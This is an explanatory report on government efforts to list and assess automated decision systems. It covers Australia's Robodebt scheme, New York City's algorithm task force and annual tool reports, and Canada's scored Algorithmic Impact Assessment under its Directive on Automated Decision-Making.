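# What happened when governments tried to inventory and assess their own automated decision systems

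## What governments set out to list and assess

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people, or supplies information that materially shapes those decisions. Governments use such systems to pay benefits, issue licences, collect debts and choose whom to investigate. Since 2017, a growing number of governments have tried to find out which systems they run and how those systems affect people. New York City was the first, followed by Canada, the Netherlands, the United States federal government, the United Kingdom and California.

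An inventory is a list of the systems a government uses, compiled from what its agencies report. An algorithm register is an inventory published for the public, usually with one descriptive page for each system. An impact assessment is a structured review of what a system may do to people, ideally done before anyone uses it. Most of these schemes depend on self-reporting, meaning the agency that uses a system decides whether the scheme covers it and how risky it is.

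### What counts as an automated decision

The simplest systems apply a fixed eligibility rule. For example, software for a grant programme might approve every household that earns less than a set amount and has lived in the city for two years, and refuse the rest. Anyone can read such a rule and predict the result, but it can still do damage when a computer applies it at speed. In the Australian state of New South Wales, the revenue agency automated its garnishee orders, which take a debt straight out of a person's bank account. The agency issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024). A senior barrister later advised that the system had been unlawful for about three years, because no authorised person had done the reasoning that the law required before an order went out.

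A statistical risk score estimates how likely something is, such as fraud or reoffending, and an official decides what to do about it. Police in New South Wales used a standardised risk assessment to help choose people for closer policing, and to choose the tactics officers would use on them. An officer remained involved throughout, but the score still influenced whose homes police visited. Critics objected for years to the number of young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people whom police selected, and in 2023 the force stopped using the programme on young people.

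General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. ChatGPT appeared among the technologies on a 2024 list of New South Wales systems, according to Cyber Daily's *NSW public sector using or developing over 275 ADM and AI tools* (2024). An official who uses a chatbot to polish a newsletter has not automated any decision, but if the same official rules on a benefit appeal from the chatbot's summary of it, the chatbot has materially informed a decision about someone. The software and licence are identical in both cases, so an inventory-keeper cannot use purchasing records to determine how the chatbot is being used.

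Experts disagree about what counts as an automated decision system. Weatherall and colleagues included software that only guides an official through a process or automates part of the fact-finding. The legal scholar Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, excludes automation that aids a human decision-maker without effectively replacing one. The police risk score would be listed under the broader definition but probably not under Carney's narrower one. Neither definition requires a system to use artificial intelligence, and the system behind the most expensive failure in this field used none.

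### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's federal government ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover overpaid social security. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. The scheme compared payment records with tax records. For many people, it spread a year's income evenly across the year and treated the difference between that average and their reported income as evidence of an overpayment.

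In a hypothetical case, someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, then stops work to study and claims a student payment from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The Australian financial year runs from July to June, so the software averages the earnings to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. It then wrongly counts A$13,000 as undeclared earnings for the 13 fortnights on the student payment, which results in a debt. Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

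Her circumstances were ordinary. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme, reported his results on the policy blog Austaxpolicy in 2023. Among recipients with any earnings, the share whose income stayed stable over a financial year ranged from less than 3% for youth payments to 5–10% for parenting payments. Averaging was therefore wrong for nearly all recipients with a wage. Carney points out that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady income. A basic statistical check before launch could have caught the flaw.

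Carney, drawing on that inquiry, reports that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and that the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. An earlier Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that about 433,000 people were affected, so official bodies differed over the size of even this heavily investigated scheme. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement that includes A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, taking the total cost above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Some people the scheme pursued went without food, and some died by suicide.

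The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) judged the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the passage on the day the report came out, in remarks titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Robodebt and a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits became standard examples in arguments for making governments disclose their algorithms. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists Robodebt among several controversies that secrecy made worse and argues that earlier disclosure could have reduced some of the harm.

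That is only partly convincing, because the public knew about Robodebt for most of its life. It drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and Carney writes that by March 2018 every interested Australian knew that some crude automation lay behind the debts. The method stayed secret, and an inventory entry reading "automated debt review, in use" would have told the public almost nothing new. The Royal Commission recommended more than a list. It wanted departments to tell people when automation is in use and explain it in plain language, to open the rules and algorithms to independent experts, and to give people a clear route to a review. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. As of 2026, Carney believes the workings of a similar scheme would still be secret under the reforms made so far.

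### The steps of a scheme

A government that wants to prevent the next Robodebt has to get through seven steps, whatever its law calls them:

1. Find the system, which may sit inside a larger database or a supplier's product.
2. Decide whether it counts under the scheme's definition.
3. Rate its risk, so that scarce reviewers spend their time on the systems that can hurt people.
4. Assess the risky ones: test their accuracy, their legal basis and their effects on different groups.
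5. Publish the result in terms that an affected person could understand.
6. Act on it by fixing the system, adding safeguards or switching it off.
7. Have someone outside the agency check that all this happened.

The order of these steps varies. Some governments publish before they assess, and some never reach the last step. But a system left out at an early step usually misses all the later ones.

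### Where schemes fail

Schemes fail in four places: definitions, disclosure, capacity and follow-through. New South Wales illustrates most of them. The state's Ombudsman, an independent officer who investigates complaints about public bodies, commissioned Weatherall and colleagues to survey 206 state bodies and all 128 local councils in 2023. The Ombudsman published the results in *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024), which was, as far as the office knew, the first attempt at a comprehensive list in any Australian jurisdiction.

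A definition fails when it leaves out systems that affect people or lets officials count the same thing in different ways. At the state's registry of births, deaths and marriages, some staff thought they should report LifeLink, a large system with many functions, while others thought they should report one of those functions, the online birth registration service. Heavily automated agencies such as Transport tended to report a few big systems, while small councils reported small ones. For this reason, Weatherall and colleagues call their work "a mapping, not a counting".

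Whether a system counts as AI matters more when safeguards depend on it. At the time of the survey, the state's own assurance framework covered only AI, so a scheme that averaged incomes with simple arithmetic would not have been covered. The framework required outside review only in limited circumstances, such as when a project cost more than A$5 million or still carried a mid-range or higher risk after mitigation. It also did not apply to systems older than March 2022, though some systems on the list had been running for more than a decade. The Ombudsman also found that some agencies wrongly assumed a system falls outside the definition whenever a human takes part at some point.

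Disclosure fails when an agency knows about a system and does not report it, or describes it too vaguely to be of use. Only 77 of the 206 state bodies answered the survey. There were innocent reasons, including a state election and questionnaires that may have gone to the wrong desk. But some officials also said informally that their colleagues might hold back details for fear of unwanted scrutiny, or of calls to stop using a system. (No department head gave this as a reason, and no agency cited it when declining to take part.)

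The Ombudsman then wrote to every department, enclosing the draft list and asking what was missing. All of them replied, including those that had ignored the researchers, and the office did not use any of its legal powers. The count for state bodies rose by 46%, from 136 systems to 198, and the full count, including councils, rose from 213 to 275. The original count evidently depended more on who had answered the researchers than on how much automation the state had.

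Capacity depends on staff, expertise and overview. An agency may be willing to report but not know what systems it has. Few New South Wales departments had a single unit that knew about all their systems, and many had never tried to list them. Fewer than half of the systems reported to the researchers had any legal input at the design stage. Overseers can lack capacity too. Carney notes that the parliamentary committees that looked into Robodebt lacked both the staff and the expert submissions to uncover its fatal legal flaw.

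Follow-through fails when people in government learn of a problem but change nothing, or when a rule requires a safeguard and nobody checks that it exists. Robodebt is again the clearest example. Some people had won tribunal appeals by February 2017, yet the government continued the scheme until November 2019, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report. In Carney's account, officials gamed the tribunal process to avoid accountability, the federal ombudsman's office failed to scrutinise whether the scheme was legal, and it took a court case to end the scheme.

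These failures need different remedies. A tighter definition will not help an agency that has no staff to apply it, and hiring more people will not help if officials prefer not to answer. The first three failures often look the same from outside because each leaves a system off the list.

### Estimating what is missing

Nobody can tell from an inventory alone how complete it is. An agency that lists 40 systems may have 40 or 400, and describing the 40 in more detail does not show which. Learning anything about the true total requires a second source that does not depend on the agency's own answers.

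One such source is an independent list, which journalists, researchers or campaigners compile from contracts, records requests and other public material. Weatherall and colleagues did something similar alongside the survey, searching government websites, annual reports and procurement records for sixteen terms, such as "machine learning" and "decision support". They found 977 possible instances of automated decision-making and rated 530 of them highly relevant. Only 12% to 18% of the systems in the survey turned up in the search, so the survey was not simply a shorter version of the same list.

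The researchers warn that the gap is not a count of missing systems. The search picked up old proposals, abandoned pilots and medical software that the survey had excluded, and it missed systems described in other words. It also relied on what agencies had published, so it could not find systems they had never mentioned publicly. Still, each method found systems that the other had not, which is fair evidence that neither was close to complete.

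With cleaner lists one could go further and estimate the total, using a method that ecologists apply to wild animals. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an inventory holds 100 systems and a team of journalists independently identifies 50, of which 25 are on the inventory. The inventory has caught half of the journalists' sample. If it caught half of everything, about 200 systems exist:

100 × 50 ÷ 25 = 200

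The estimate is reliable only if both lists cover the same kind of system, and if being on one list does not change a system's chance of being on the other. The second condition often fails, because a system that an agency does not disclose is also hard for journalists to find. In that case the true total is higher than the estimate. The New South Wales lists do not meet the first condition.

The other option is an audit. An auditor with legal powers can enter an agency and compare the systems it is running with those it reported. This can reveal missing systems and test whether the descriptions of listed ones are true, which an independent list generally cannot do. The New South Wales researchers had to accept most answers as given. The Ombudsman acknowledged that the office now knew of 275 systems but did not know how each had been designed, tested or legally checked.

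All of this matters because losses at successive steps multiply. Take an invented government with 100 systems risky enough to need a proper assessment. Its inventory finds 80% of them, officials rate 70% of those correctly, and reviewers properly assess 60% of the correctly rated ones:

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.336

About 34 of the 100 risky systems get a proper assessment. Twenty never reach the list, 24 are listed with too low a rating, and about 22 are rated correctly but not adequately reviewed. None of the three rates looks disastrous on its own. A minister relying on the scheme's records could truthfully announce that 60% of the government's known high-risk systems had been properly assessed, because the records omit the 20 unlisted systems and show the 24 underrated ones as low-risk. Even if the government hired enough reviewers to raise that 60% to 100%, 44 risky systems would still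 not be assessed.

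## New York City's task force, 2017 to 2019, and what replaced it

New York City's task force stalled at the first two of the seven steps, finding the systems and deciding which ones count. The city later began reporting annually, and by 2026 its published inventory listed 86 tools, though state auditors still did not consider it complete.

### How a disclosure bill became a task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the city council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have required agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing. Agencies would also have had to let members of the public inspect and test the systems. Vacca was in his last term and had been unable to answer constituents' questions about what these systems decided.

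*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) gives the fullest account of what happened to the bill. Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer who had testified at the bill's hearing, edited it for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI at New York University. Her contributors were campaigners as well as historians, but the city's own report confirms much of their account.

At the hearing in October 2017, city officials doubted that agencies could carry out the bill as written. They also worried that publishing code would expose the city's technical systems to attack, and that people who understood how a system worked would game it. Most public witnesses supported the bill. Some could cite a recent example. A month earlier, journalists had revealed that the city's medical examiner had used a faulty algorithm to analyse DNA in thousands of criminal cases.

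A compromise draft then circulated that dropped the source code requirement and instead required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in use, with its purpose and the decisions it affected. The city would also have had to say how it would release technical information about each system, or explain in writing why it could not. This largely met the security objection, since officials could have named a system while keeping its workings private.

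The version that reached the committee on 7 December dropped all the disclosure requirements and only set up a task force, which would have to make recommendations about systems that nobody had listed. The council passed the bill 47–0 four days later, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

### Who sat on the task force, and what it could not do

The law gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six matters:

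- which systems the new procedures should cover
- how a person affected by a decision could get an explanation
- how to find out whether a system fell harder on some groups, such as people of one race or age
- what to do when it had harmed someone in such a group
- how to tell the public enough to judge each system
- whether the city could feasibly archive old systems and their data

De Blasio appointed the task force's members in May 2018. According to the final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019), the group had 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers with other jobs. Eleven members came from outside government, including the computer scientists Jeannette Wing and Julia Stoyanovich, several civil rights lawyers, the head of a technology industry group, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now. The other six worked for city agencies such as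 the police, the schools and the child welfare service. All three co-chairs were city officials.

Outsiders held a majority on the task force, but the law gave it no power to demand information from agencies. The mayor or the chair could exclude members from meetings that might touch on police operations or a supplier's proprietary information, and no agency had to follow the recommendations. The law also covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints. The New South Wales Ombudsman, by contrast, had legal powers it could use if needed.

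### The spreadsheet problem

Local Law 49 defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that someone uses "to make or assist in making decisions". Read literally, this definition covers a spreadsheet formula that totals a column if a clerk checks the total before deciding something. It could also cover an internet search.

The Task Force used both examples and concluded that the definition might cover an unmanageable number of tools, many of them used for routine tasks. The law also contained a narrower term, "agency automated decision system", for systems behind decisions that affect the public. That term excludes a spreadsheet for ordering stationery but includes one that adds up a household's income to settle a benefit claim. After Robodebt, it is hard to argue that the benefits spreadsheet should be excluded.

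Members disagreed about how much the breadth of the definition mattered. Some preferred to keep the broad wording because a tighter definition could exclude a tool that later turned out to need scrutiny. Others thought the broad wording would distract the city from the systems the law was meant to cover and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. Members proposed alternatives over many months but agreed on none.

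Critics outside city government defined automated decision systems by their purpose. Richardson and her contributors included any data-driven technology that an agency uses to do such things as predict people's behaviour, single them out, allocate scarce resources or reduce an official's discretion. Whittaker endorsed their report while serving on the task force. This approach handles the spreadsheet problem better than a description of the technology can, because the same formula can count as an automated decision system in a benefits office but not in a supply room. However, it requires someone to ask each agency what it does with its tools, which the city had not done.

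In spring 2019 the co-chairs published a checklist for deciding whether a tool was covered, but a public forum in May showed that members disagreed about its contents. The Task Force eventually gave up on a definition and proposed criteria for ranking systems by priority. These included whether a tool used machine learning or personal information, how easily someone could explain it, and how serious and lasting its effects might be.

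Ranking was a sensible approach because it took consequences into account. But the task force gave the criteria no weights, and some could conflict. One contrasted tools that analyse sensitive data with "tabulation or basic mathematical formulas". A system that averaged people's incomes would rank low on that criterion and very high on the one about financial harm. The task force left a future office to decide which criterion should take priority.

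### The April 2019 hearing

On 4 April 2019 the council's technology committee called in the co-chairs to report on their progress. Jeff Thamkittikasem, the chair and director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, testified that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems, either for the task force or for the public, but would develop criteria for recognising an automated decision system. Under questioning, the co-chairs admitted that the task force had still not agreed on a definition. Its members had also not examined any system in use in New York, although the outside members had asked repeatedly, according to Richardson. One outside member told the committee that the task force could not do its job without information about these systems and asked the council to help get it.

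Officials had good reasons for their caution, which they gave at the 2017 hearing and in the final report. The definition was so broad that agency staff might have spent months cataloguing spreadsheets with no agreed point at which to stop. Disclosure also posed a security risk, because details of a fraud-detection system are useful to fraudsters. Suppliers owned some of the software, and most task force members accepted that proprietary restrictions can limit what the public sees. The city also had to protect residents' privacy.

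These are good reasons for withholding source code, data and some technical documents, but much weaker reasons for withholding a tool's name, owner and purpose, which reveal very little to a hacker or a competitor. The argument about burden was the strongest, but the city could have started with a few large agencies and the systems that affected people most. Its own report later recommended a similar phased approach.

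The city eventually worked out a legal review process, and members saw four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. None came from the Administration for Children's Services, the child welfare agency, even though one of its deputy commissioners sat on the task force. In May 2018, the month the mayor appointed the members, that agency had started using a model to rank families under investigation by the predicted risk of severe harm to a child.

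### AI Now's independent list

On 11 April 2019, a week after the hearing, AI Now published a chart of automated decision systems known to be in use in New York, with examples from other places. Its researchers drew on media reports and other public documents to give people something concrete to discuss at the task force's upcoming forums. In March, the city comptroller, New York's elected financial watchdog, had written to the co-chairs to ask about eight types of system that agencies were using. People outside the task force could evidently name systems that its members had not been shown.

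With no official inventory to set beside it, the chart could not show how many systems the city had in total.

### Two reports, two explanations

De Blasio released the official report on 19 November 2019. On 4 December, AI Now published a shadow report, a counterpart to the official one by outside critics. Its 27 contributors wrote it before seeing the city's text, so it does not respond to the official recommendations.

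The Task Force proposed a central body, which it called an "Organizational Structure", to guide agencies, answer the public's questions and develop ways of testing for unequal effects. Agencies would report certain information about their highest-priority systems where law and security allowed. The Task Force recommended that the new body design most of the procedures that Local Law 49 had asked about. Members disagreed about whether the body should have enforcement powers, so the recommendations did not include any. The Task Force acknowledged in its report that reaching consensus sometimes meant choosing a more general recommendation over a specific one.

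The shadow report is much more useful to another government planning a similar exercise. It includes a chronology of the process, recommendations for particular agencies, and advice on running a task force.

The two accounts mostly agree on the basic facts. Task force members never settled on a definition of "automated decision system", and they argued over whether they should see real systems. The official explanation is that the field was new, the members were busy volunteers, and lawyers, engineers and officials had no shared vocabulary. The critics put more blame on officials who would not release the information they held.

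The two accounts also describe the public consultation differently, though they can both be accurate. The task force reported two forums, community sessions across all five boroughs, and more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members. Richardson adds that public comments at the first forum ended half an hour early, without explanation, and that the task force's website never advertised the summer meetings.

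The critics have the better case on the main point. Busy schedules and a lack of shared vocabulary can explain slow progress, but not why members had seen no examples after almost a year. The official report confirms that some members pressed to see examples and that the city had to approve the four they did see.

### From an algorithms officer to annual reports

On the day he released the report, de Blasio signed an executive order creating an algorithms management and policy officer. The city cut the position in 2022 under Mayor Eric Adams and gave its duties to the new Office of Technology and Innovation, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

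A week after the task force reported, Council Member Peter Koo introduced a bill to make agencies report their automated decision systems every year. It became Local Law 35 of 2022, which in effect brought back part of what the council had dropped in December 2017.

The technology office explains the law's test in the latest annual report, New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). An agency must report a tool only if it meets three conditions:

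1. It uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method.
2. It makes decisions about policies and how to implement them, or helps someone make them.
3. Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, safety, benefits or other interests.

The first condition eliminates the spreadsheet problem by again depending on the type of technology. It would probably miss a scheme such as Robodebt, as would the New South Wales assurance framework.

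| Year covered | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

The figures for 2025 were still the latest when the policy journal Vital City published *AI and the City* in November 2026. The health department reported the most tools, with 17, followed by the Mayor's Office with 12. The police reported three.

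The total rose by 31 tools in the last year. Nearly all of the increase came from agencies that already took part, since the only two new offices reported two tools between them. Some of those agencies had surely bought or built new tools, but others may just have reported more fully. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) noted that at least one agency and four mayoral offices listed ChatGPT for jobs such as drafting emails and suggesting social media posts. Those uses do not seem to meet the third condition. Agencies apparently report some tools that they do not have to, which makes the total an even poorer guide to how many important systems the city has.

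### What the annual reports leave out

Of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025, 39 reported no tools. They include the departments of finance, probation and buildings, and the housing authority. Some of those reports are no doubt correct, but the process relies on agencies to disclose their own tools. The same problem was starker in California, where agencies at first declared no high-risk systems. It also exists in New York State, where *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public.

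At a council hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard, speaking for the technology office, said that compliance had been 100% in all four years, according to a transcript from citymeetings.nyc (2024), a website that covers the city's public meetings. That appears to mean that every agency replied, even if only to say it had no tools. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, who then chaired the technology committee, asked why the reports no longer gave the number of tools "identified" alongside the number "reported". Foard attributed the change to the move from de Blasio's executive order to Local Law 35. Having both figures would have given some indication of how many tools agencies had considered and left out.

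At the same hearing, the office said it worked with 45 agencies and had recently brought in 24 more offices, including the council, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). The 58 agencies in the report for 2025 include only one of the five borough presidents and do not include the council.

The entries have become quite informative. For example, the child welfare model that the task force did not review now has a long entry. The agency can give an extra quality check to about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year, and the model selects those in which a child seems most likely to suffer physical or sexual abuse in the next two years. Neither the reviewers nor the caseworkers see the scores. The agency trained the model on 815,284 past observations and tested it on another 205,241.

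City & State reported that this tool had drawn criticism for using variables linked to poverty, such as neighbourhood and family size. The entry describes the inputs only as the agency's own records of a family's past and present involvement with child welfare. A parent could learn from it what the score is for and who sees it, but not whether the family's neighbourhood affects the score, how often the model was wrong in testing, or whether its mistakes fall more heavily on poor families. The third of Local Law 49's six questions concerned this kind of unequal effect.

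### Audits and a new office

The first outside check came from the state. Auditors working for Tom DiNapoli, the State Comptroller, examined the city's use of AI between 2019 and 2022, sampling the child welfare, police, education and buildings departments. They reported in February 2023 that agencies had to disclose some uses of AI each year but had no rules or guidance on how to use it, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site. They also found that the buildings department lets façade inspectors use AI to spot defects without requiring them to disclose it, as the Forum, a local newspaper, reported. The department's zero for 2025 may therefore be correct under the law and still leave out AI used in safety inspections.

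Later in 2023, Adams published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. By November 2025 his technology office said it had "addressed" 35 of them, without making clear how many it had finished. That month the council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act. One created an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess tools before agencies use them, take public complaints and carry out corrective action. That bill passed 48–0, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The other two called for citywide standards and a public list of the systems the office has assessed. An advocate from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, had complained at a hearing that the bills did not say what the standards should be or what an audit should test.

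On paper this is a much stronger body than the 2018 task force, because it can examine systems and act on what it finds. It would also separate two jobs that the technology office had combined: running the inventory and running MyCity, an online portal with a chatbot whose faults included advising business owners to break the law. An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) found that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The technology office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations about MyCity. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, got rid of the chatbot soon afterwards. He had cited it as an example of his predecessor's wasteful spending.

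According to QNS (2025), a Queens news site, the city council passed a bill in December 2025 to create another task force, which would study how AI and algorithmic tools are entering city agencies. The bill was part of a package to protect civil servants.

DiNapoli's auditors found in an August 2026 follow-up that the city had only partly carried out each of their three 2023 recommendations. The city had written definitions and preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), it still lacked a complete inventory, relied on agencies to report their own tools, and left some risk assessments voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reported that there was still no consensus on how to define AI. The technology office replied that its latest report had documented a record number of tools.

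The city was supposed to create the accountability office by June 2026. In July City Hall said the work was moving ahead, but by late August it had announced nothing further. The budget includes $1.4 million for six employees, or about one for every 14 listed tools, not counting any that agencies left out. Richardson, who edited the shadow report, now advises City Hall on technology, and Gutiérrez has said she finds the new administration encouraging.

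## Canada's scored impact assessment, 2019 to 2026

Unlike New York, which started with a list of its systems and struggled to get any further, Canada's federal government started with rules for automated decisions. The rules, introduced in April 2019, include a scored questionnaire that departments must complete before they start using a new system. The government did not publish a list of its AI systems until November 2025.

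The rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the rest of the federal government. The directive binds officials but is not a statute. The senior official in charge of a programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for following it.

### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to administrative decisions, which officials make under legal powers and which affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit, admitting someone to Canada, approving a drug and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it contributes to such a decision at any point, even when an officer makes the final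 decision.

This approach avoids two of the problems that came up in New York and New South Wales. First, software does not have to use AI to be covered. Even a set of hand-written rules can be covered if it replaces or assists human judgment. Second, whether a chatbot is covered depends on what officials use it for. A chatbot that directs people to government websites is exempt, but one that an officer uses to recommend a course of action is covered. So is software that summarises an applicant's file for the officer deciding whether they are eligible.

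Simple arithmetic is harder to classify. The guide exempts systems that only automate calculations or apply clear rules from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. A department running something like Robodebt could try to claim this exemption, since averaging is a calculation. The claim should fail, because the averaging replaced the checks an official would have made to find out what someone earned each fortnight. But the department itself would decide whether the exemption applied.

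Several other exemptions have little to do with how much harm a system could cause:

- Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them. Using an old system on a new group of people counts as a significant modification, but routine retraining of a model usually does not.
- The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is not one of them, and neither are the armed forces, although the defence department is.
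- National security systems are outside the directive, though the Secretariat asks departments to follow as much of it as they safely can.
- Systems used only for research are exempt, but a pilot that affects real applicants is not.

### What each impact level requires

The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, places each system at one of four levels. Level I is for decisions with little or no impact, usually brief and reversible. Level IV is for decisions with very high impact, which are often permanent. These were the main requirements in the April 2023 version of the directive:

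| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same, plus published documentation about the system | As for Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | As for Level II | As for Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
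| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The boundary between Levels II and III matters most because below it, software can refuse someone a benefit without any person looking at the case. Some duties are the same at every level, including consulting lawyers at the start, monitoring results and offering people any available routes of appeal.

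### How the answers become a level

The current questionnaire has 106 questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page last updated in May 2026. Answers to 65 of them count toward a risk score, and answers to the other 41 count toward a separate mitigation score for what the department does to reduce the risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
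|---|---:|---:|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

A department fills in the questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch, then publishes the second version. The calculation has four steps:

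1. Add up the risk points to get a raw impact score out of 169.
2. Add up the mitigation points to get a score out of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Scores up to 25% are Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and 76–100% is Level IV.

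Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about impact, and the type of decision is worth only 8 points out of 169. A system that scored the maximum for both decision and impact but zero on everything else would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but a crude one that holds little sensitive data could do a lot of harm and still get a moderate rating.

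The mitigation discount is also all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no discount, while one with 62 gets the same discount as one with 77.

Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for the mitigation questions, since a department should not get credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on the risk questions the rule can understate the risk, because a department that does not know the answer gets the same points as one that knows the risk is low.

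### How a small change can move a system to another level

Take a hypothetical department that wants a model to score applications for a disability benefit. Its risk answers, in the order of the table above, come to:

12 + 9 + 8 + 8 + 27 + 26 = 90 points

90 ÷ 169 = 53.3%

The department has 60 mitigation points, or 77.9% of the maximum. That is too few to reduce the system's impact score, so the system is at Level III. At that level, a person must make each final decision, and the department's top official must approve the launch.

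Now suppose the department finds two more mitigation points, perhaps by documenting one more safeguard. Its mitigation score rises to 80.5%, and the discount applies:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points

76.5 ÷ 169 = 45.3%

The system is now at Level II, though applicants face almost the same risk as before. Under the 2023 requirements, the model could refuse applicants on its own, and the top official would not have to approve it.

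The rule on unknown answers can have the same effect. If the department could not answer data questions worth six of its risk points, its raw score would fall to 84, or 49.7%, which would put the system at Level II even without the discount.

The discount moves any system with a raw score between roughly 51% and 59% from Level III to Level II. There is a reasonable case for giving lighter rules to departments with strong safeguards. However, the department reports those safeguards itself, and in this example the lighter rules remove the person who might have caught the model's mistakes.

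### How many assessments departments have published

By February 2021, nearly two years after the directive took effect, the government had published one assessment, submitted by the Treasury Board. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021) attributes this finding to the Globe and Mail, which also reported that the defence department had used two AI hiring services in an executive recruitment campaign without assessing either. A spokesperson said the department had not needed to because AI did not make the final hiring decisions.

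That was a poor reason, since the directive already covered systems that only recommended a decision. A better reason, which the department could have given, was that the directive then applied only to services for people outside government, so it did not protect public servants or many applicants for public service jobs.

The total had reached five by 2022, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, the officials who oversaw the directive. They attributed the low number mainly to the April 2020 cut-off and the pandemic, and thought some departments might not have heard of the directive. Breaking the directive can in theory lead to anything from extra training to financial penalties, but the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone.

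Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. They covered systems for finding air cargo that might contain explosives, supporting decisions on veterans' disability benefits and sorting images of child sexual abuse for the police. More have followed. The immigration department published one on facial recognition for passports in August 2025, according to the Government of Canada's open data portal.

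Nearly half of the 22 came from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). IRCC said in *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question, that it had received a perfect score for compliance in the government's internal management review. Outsiders had no official list of systems to check that score against, though IRCC may well be the most diligent department.

Late assessments are also hard to identify. Until April 2023 the directive required departments to publish their assessments but set no deadline, so a department could launch a system, publish the assessment much later and still comply.

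### The case against a self-completed questionnaire

The department that wants to use a system also answers the questions about it. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications researcher at Concordia University who took part in consultations on the tool, considered it useful but described two criticisms to Borthwick: that a questionnaire may be too limited a way to evaluate a system, and that the score leaves room for interpretation. He also wanted to know who ultimately decides which systems are assessed.

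The Treasury Board replied that institutions are responsible for publishing their own assessments and that more would appear as they became available. It did not say who would notice if an institution never published one.

Kaye was also concerned that people can misread a numerical score and trust it too much. Benoit Deshaies, who ran the Secretariat's responsible AI team, told her that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Many of the early ones came from IT departments, whose staff did not always know much about human rights or law. His team holds monthly meetings and comments on drafts, but departments do not have to work with it. He thinks those that do produce better assessments.

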